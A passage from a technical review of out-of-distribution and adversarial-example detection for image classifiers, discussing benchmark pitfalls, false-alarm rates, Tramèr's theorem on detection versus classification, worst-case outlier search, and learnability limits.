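Swapping the inlier and outlier datasets can also reverse a result, as it did for the compressor ratio on CIFAR-10 and CelebA (39% one way, 98% the other). In their main comparison, Glazunov and Zarras used clothes and digits each as both inliers and outliers, but CIFAR-10 only as inliers and SVHN only as outliers.

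### Missing competitors and borrowed outliers

Leaving a strong competitor out of a comparison makes a new score look better. Glazunov and Zarras, for example, did not compare the hole indicator with their own best earlier score. Tuning a detector on outliers like those in the test also makes it look better, as it did for the Mahalanobis detector.

Careful comparisons also use outliers to tune detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tuned detectors on a held-out set that contained both inliers and outliers. Tuning every detector the same way makes the ranking fairer, but the AUROCs may still be higher than a developer without outliers could achieve.

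Outliers can also enter a classifier's training data through pretraining. Li and colleagues' 2025 critique of detection methods used ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the usual thousand ImageNet categories. The pictures come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which some classifiers are pretrained. Those classifiers had much higher AUROCs than others of similar accuracy, probably because their pretraining had already included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

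### Near outliers and larger images

Current benchmarks address some of these problems. Krumpl and colleagues use ImageNet photographs as inliers, at 224 by 224 pixels, and eight sets of outliers in four groups:

- Near: two collections of objects that resemble ImageNet categories but belong to none of them.
- Far: photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), surface textures (Textures) and a broad mix of other pictures.
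- Extreme: MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing.
- Synthetic: artificial images that probe specific weaknesses, such as the response to a failed sensor.

Classifier-based scores are unreliable on tests of this kind. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers, scoring each input by its highest softmax probability. They set the threshold to accept 95% of inliers and counted the outliers it also accepted. A standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures and 66% of the textures. A much larger network trained on internet-scale data accepted 56% and 48%.

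Generative scores do not solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet, which works on compressed versions of 256-by-256-pixel images. They scored each input by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, even though it was never trained on them.

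The feature densities of Järve and colleagues also scored lower than the best classifier-based detector on near outliers from ImageNet (59% against 84%), even though they used a classifier's features. DUO reached 88% with ImageNet inliers, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with classifier-based scores, because its main competitors were other generative methods. The evidence so far favours classifiers on large images. Part of their advantage comes from class labels, which a VAE like Glazunov's doesn't use. The hole indicator has no results on images larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

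### How training changes the ranking

Even on a good benchmark, the best detector for one network may be a poor choice for another. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by running 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Some were trained on adversarial examples, some on heavily altered images, and some for longer or with a different objective.

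They then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of outlier explained 34%, and the particular combination of detector and training method explained 21%, far more than either the detector or the training method did alone. Without the near outliers, the combination's share rose to 33%. Every detector performs poorly on near outliers, which partly hides the differences between detectors.

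Some detectors rely on patterns that ordinary training produces. ReAct, for example, limits unusually large activations before it computes a score. Training on blended images compresses the network's features, which leaves less of a difference for such a method to use. SCALE, which also adjusts the activations, had the best average rank over all 56 networks, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, was steadier, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower than on the standard network.

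A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then declined slightly. The correlation beyond that point was only −0.08, so the evidence that greater accuracy stopped helping is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The study also found that some detectors partly detect the classifier's mistakes. The highest softmax probability separated outliers from correctly classified inliers with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified inliers with an AUROC of only 68%. GRAM reached 90% in both cases. Many of the false alarms from a softmax-based filter would therefore be normal images that the classifier misclassifies.

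These results concern one classifier architecture, though a smaller test on transformers supported the main findings. If generative models are just as sensitive, the hole indicator's ranking could change when every score is computed with the same trained VAE.

### From error rates to false alarms

An AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms will be false, because that depends on how rare abnormal inputs are. Suppose 100 of a filter's 10,000 inputs are abnormal and its threshold catches 80 of them. The false alarms come from the 9,900 normal inputs.

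| FPR80 | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 1,218 | 1,298 | 6% |
| 56.21% | 5,565 | 5,645 | 1.4% |
| 0.8% | 79 | 159 | 50% |

The first row is close to the hole indicator's results for several attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the second is its result for the CW attack on SVHN, assuming that attacks are the positive class. For half the alarms to be correct, the FPR80 would have to be about one-fifteenth of its value in the first row. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were abnormal, an FPR80 of 12.3% would be easier to accept, because 42% of alarms would be correct.

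False alarms add a lot of computation in Glazunov's algorithm, which runs HMC on every flagged input. At 2,000 gradient calculations per input, 1,298 alarms would require about 2.6 million calculations, 94% of them for normal images.

Small experiments can't show that a false positive rate is as low as a filter needs. The hole indicator had an FPR80 of 0.00% for FGSM attacks on MNIST. If that test used 128 normal images, as the other figures suggest, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In the example, that would mean about 230 false alarms, and only about a quarter of all alarms would be correct.

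### Attackers who know the detector

A high detection rate against existing attacks doesn't guarantee much protection against new ones. An attacker who knows about the VAE has a reason to craft inputs that can't be detected from its latent code. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that researchers who re-evaluated published detectors completely broke many of them.

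The experiments on the hole indicator include no attack designed to evade it. Even Glazunov's encoder attack tends to raise the indicator, because the attack moves the latent code as far as it can. The hole indicator results and the MS-SSIM gain therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the filter or don't try to avoid it.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

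Tramèr proves that, under attack, detection has a smaller advantage over classification than it seems to, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. He considers a classifier that can also reject inputs, and calls it robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within distance ε. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, which rules out a system that rejects everything.

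Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything but is robust at distance ε/2. For an input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search in step 2 will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the original system accepts x. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The original system is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any such image that it accepts.

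Error-correcting codes can likewise detect errors at twice the distance at which they can correct them. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. It is less accurate on normal images, because it also rejects those close to a boundary between classes.

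The theorem helps check whether a claim is plausible. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data were about 79% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by 4/255. A detector with 90% robustness to changes of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, which would have been a large advance. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

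This does not prove that the 12 claims are false, because the implied classifier is impractical. The search in step 2 would take far too long with a real neural network. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the main limit is a shortage of training data. His construction needs no extra data, so he considers the implied classifier just as surprising as a practical one. The argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker if someone found a way to gain robustness through slow computation.

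Better evidence comes from certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees. The theorem predicts how well a certified detector should perform based on the performance of the best certified classifier, and one recent detector for CIFAR-10 came within 3% of the prediction.

The hole indicator's AUROCs measure detection of particular attacks, not of every possible change within a fixed distance, so they don't contradict the theorem. If the filter and its classifier together resisted every such change, the theorem would imply that a classifier robust at half that distance exists. The theorem doesn't apply to outliers, because they are not small alterations of inliers.

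### Searching for the worst outliers

A fixed set of outliers leaves gaps even when nobody is attacking the system. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, look for failures by varying the outliers and searching for the one that a detector finds most normal. They describe the possible variations by a short vector z and use a function g to turn z into an image. They tried three kinds of variation:

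- Geometric changes to an existing image, such as rotation, shift and scaling, with five parameters.
- Changes to its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with four parameters.
- New images from a GAN trained on the outlier dataset, with 64 parameters.

If f is the detector's score, the method samples z from a distribution that favours low scores:

p(z) ∝ exp(−f(g(z)) / T)

The method takes 2,000 random steps and keeps the image with the lowest score. The parameter T controls how strongly it favours lower scores. Because it sometimes accepts a step towards a higher score, it can leave a region where a simpler search would get stuck.

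The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 images as inliers and SVHN images as outliers. The normalized autoencoder is a generative detector that uses reconstruction error. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, and CSI combines several scores from a network trained without labels.

| Detector | Unaltered outliers | Worst geometric change | Worst colour change | Worst GAN image |
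|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | 93.5 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

The last three detectors perform almost identically on the unaltered outliers but very differently under the search. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, tended to accept pink and cyan images as normal, even though some of its parameters had been set using part of the outlier dataset. CSI held up best here, probably because it was trained on images altered in similar ways. It did worse on faces, where its AUROC fell from 89.0% to 48.4% against the GAN's images.

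A detector with a high AUROC can still make serious errors on individual inputs, even without a search for inputs that fool it. Yoon and colleagues took the outlier that looked most normal to the detector, a house number from the ordinary test set, and counted how many of 10,000 inliers had a lower (more normal) score. A perfect detector would score all 10,000 lower, but the Mahalanobis detector, with an AUROC of 99.3%, scored only 69 lower.

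These worst-case figures show whether a search can find an input that fools the detector, not how often the detector will fail in ordinary use. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one variation in a thousand. If the search's 2,000 steps were independent, it would find such a variation 86% of the time, even though the detector would flag 99.9% of variations. The method can find weaknesses that don't show up in an average, but a developer still has to judge how likely those variations are.

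The brightness test is the closest experiment on the hole indicator, and it varied only brightness, in fixed steps. A search over rotations, colours or generated images would be a harder and more realistic test.

### When can a detector be learned?

Better testing cannot remove every limit, because a developer who has only inliers must guess what outliers will look like. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this problem with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a task is learnable if a learner with enough examples will come close to the best available rule. They derive a condition that must hold for outlier detection to be learnable, and use it to prove impossibility theorems like the one Glazunov cites.

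Learning can fail simply because inliers and outliers overlap. If inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and outliers between 1 and 3, both occur between 1 and 2, so a detector will make errors whether it accepts or rejects the values in that range.

| Share of inputs that are outliers | Error if it accepts the overlap | Error if it rejects the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

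The best rule for detecting outliers depends on how common they are. No number of inlier examples alone is enough to estimate that frequency or to determine where outliers begin to overlap with inliers.

Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For instance, the problem in the table would disappear if no input could be both an inlier and an outlier. They also use their theory to support some existing detection methods.

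Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the impossible cases become learnable when the requirement is relaxed from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires some fixed number of examples to be enough for every problem in a given family, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. They also provide learning algorithms for the cases that can be learned.

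Suppose a detector accepts anything within a certain distance of a training example and reduces that distance as it collects more examples. If there is a gap between inliers and outliers, the detector will eventually reject every outlier, however small the gap. But smaller gaps require more examples, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every gap.

Detection could require a very large number of training examples. In a ten-dimensional latent space, halving the accepted distance can multiply the number needed by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A proof that detection is learnable therefore does not guarantee that 60,000 training images will be enough.

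### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection: most detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A detector based on softmax measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and a normal ImageNet photograph can leave it unsure if the photograph contains several objects. When Li and colleagues restricted the inliers to such photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

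A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, but a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. The dogs had almost the same features as the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54%.

They also tried to measure how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers, which no real detector could do. They treated the classifier's remaining errors as unavoidable. Even for the largest network they tested, these errors exceeded 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Some of them may be avoidable, however, because a nonlinear classifier might separate cases that the linear one could not.

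They object to generative models because p(x) alone does not determine the ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x), which a detector needs. A better model of the inliers can even make detection worse. In their example, inliers and outliers follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at μ, and inputs with low density under this model count as abnormal.

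| Centre of the model | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the true value | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Very far below 0 | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The first column of results follows from their example. A model moved far below zero describes the inliers very poorly, but it ranks inputs from low to high, which is the best way to find outliers around 2. The last column extends the example to outliers on the other side, where the same model fails almost completely. The accurate model is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know where the outliers will be.

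Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted a normal distribution to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treated all features alike. The distributions fitted the inliers less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

More detail in a generative model can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, although both are normal. A detector needs a representation that keeps only the differences that matter. A VAE's latent code drops detail, but it keeps whatever helps with reconstruction, which may not be what distinguishes the outliers.

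The critique also applies to scores that measure disagreement between models. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian method would become certain of its parameters and the disagreement would vanish, but outliers would still exist. This argument is strongest for simple models, because many settings of a large network's weights can fit the same inliers and may still give different predictions elsewhere. The hole indicator avoids the argument about disagreement because it uses one set of weights, but it also measures something other than whether an input is an outlier.

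The best reply is that every detector needs a substitute for the ratio Li and colleagues want, because that ratio contains p(x | outlier), which nobody can estimate without deciding which outliers to expect. A substitute is useful if it ranks the outliers that occur above most inliers, even if it fails on other outliers. Li and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they recommend training on a wide range of classes as a practical way to improve detection.

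Their test of the most direct alternative, a classifier with an added "outlier" class, also supports the reply. They trained it on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters or mice.
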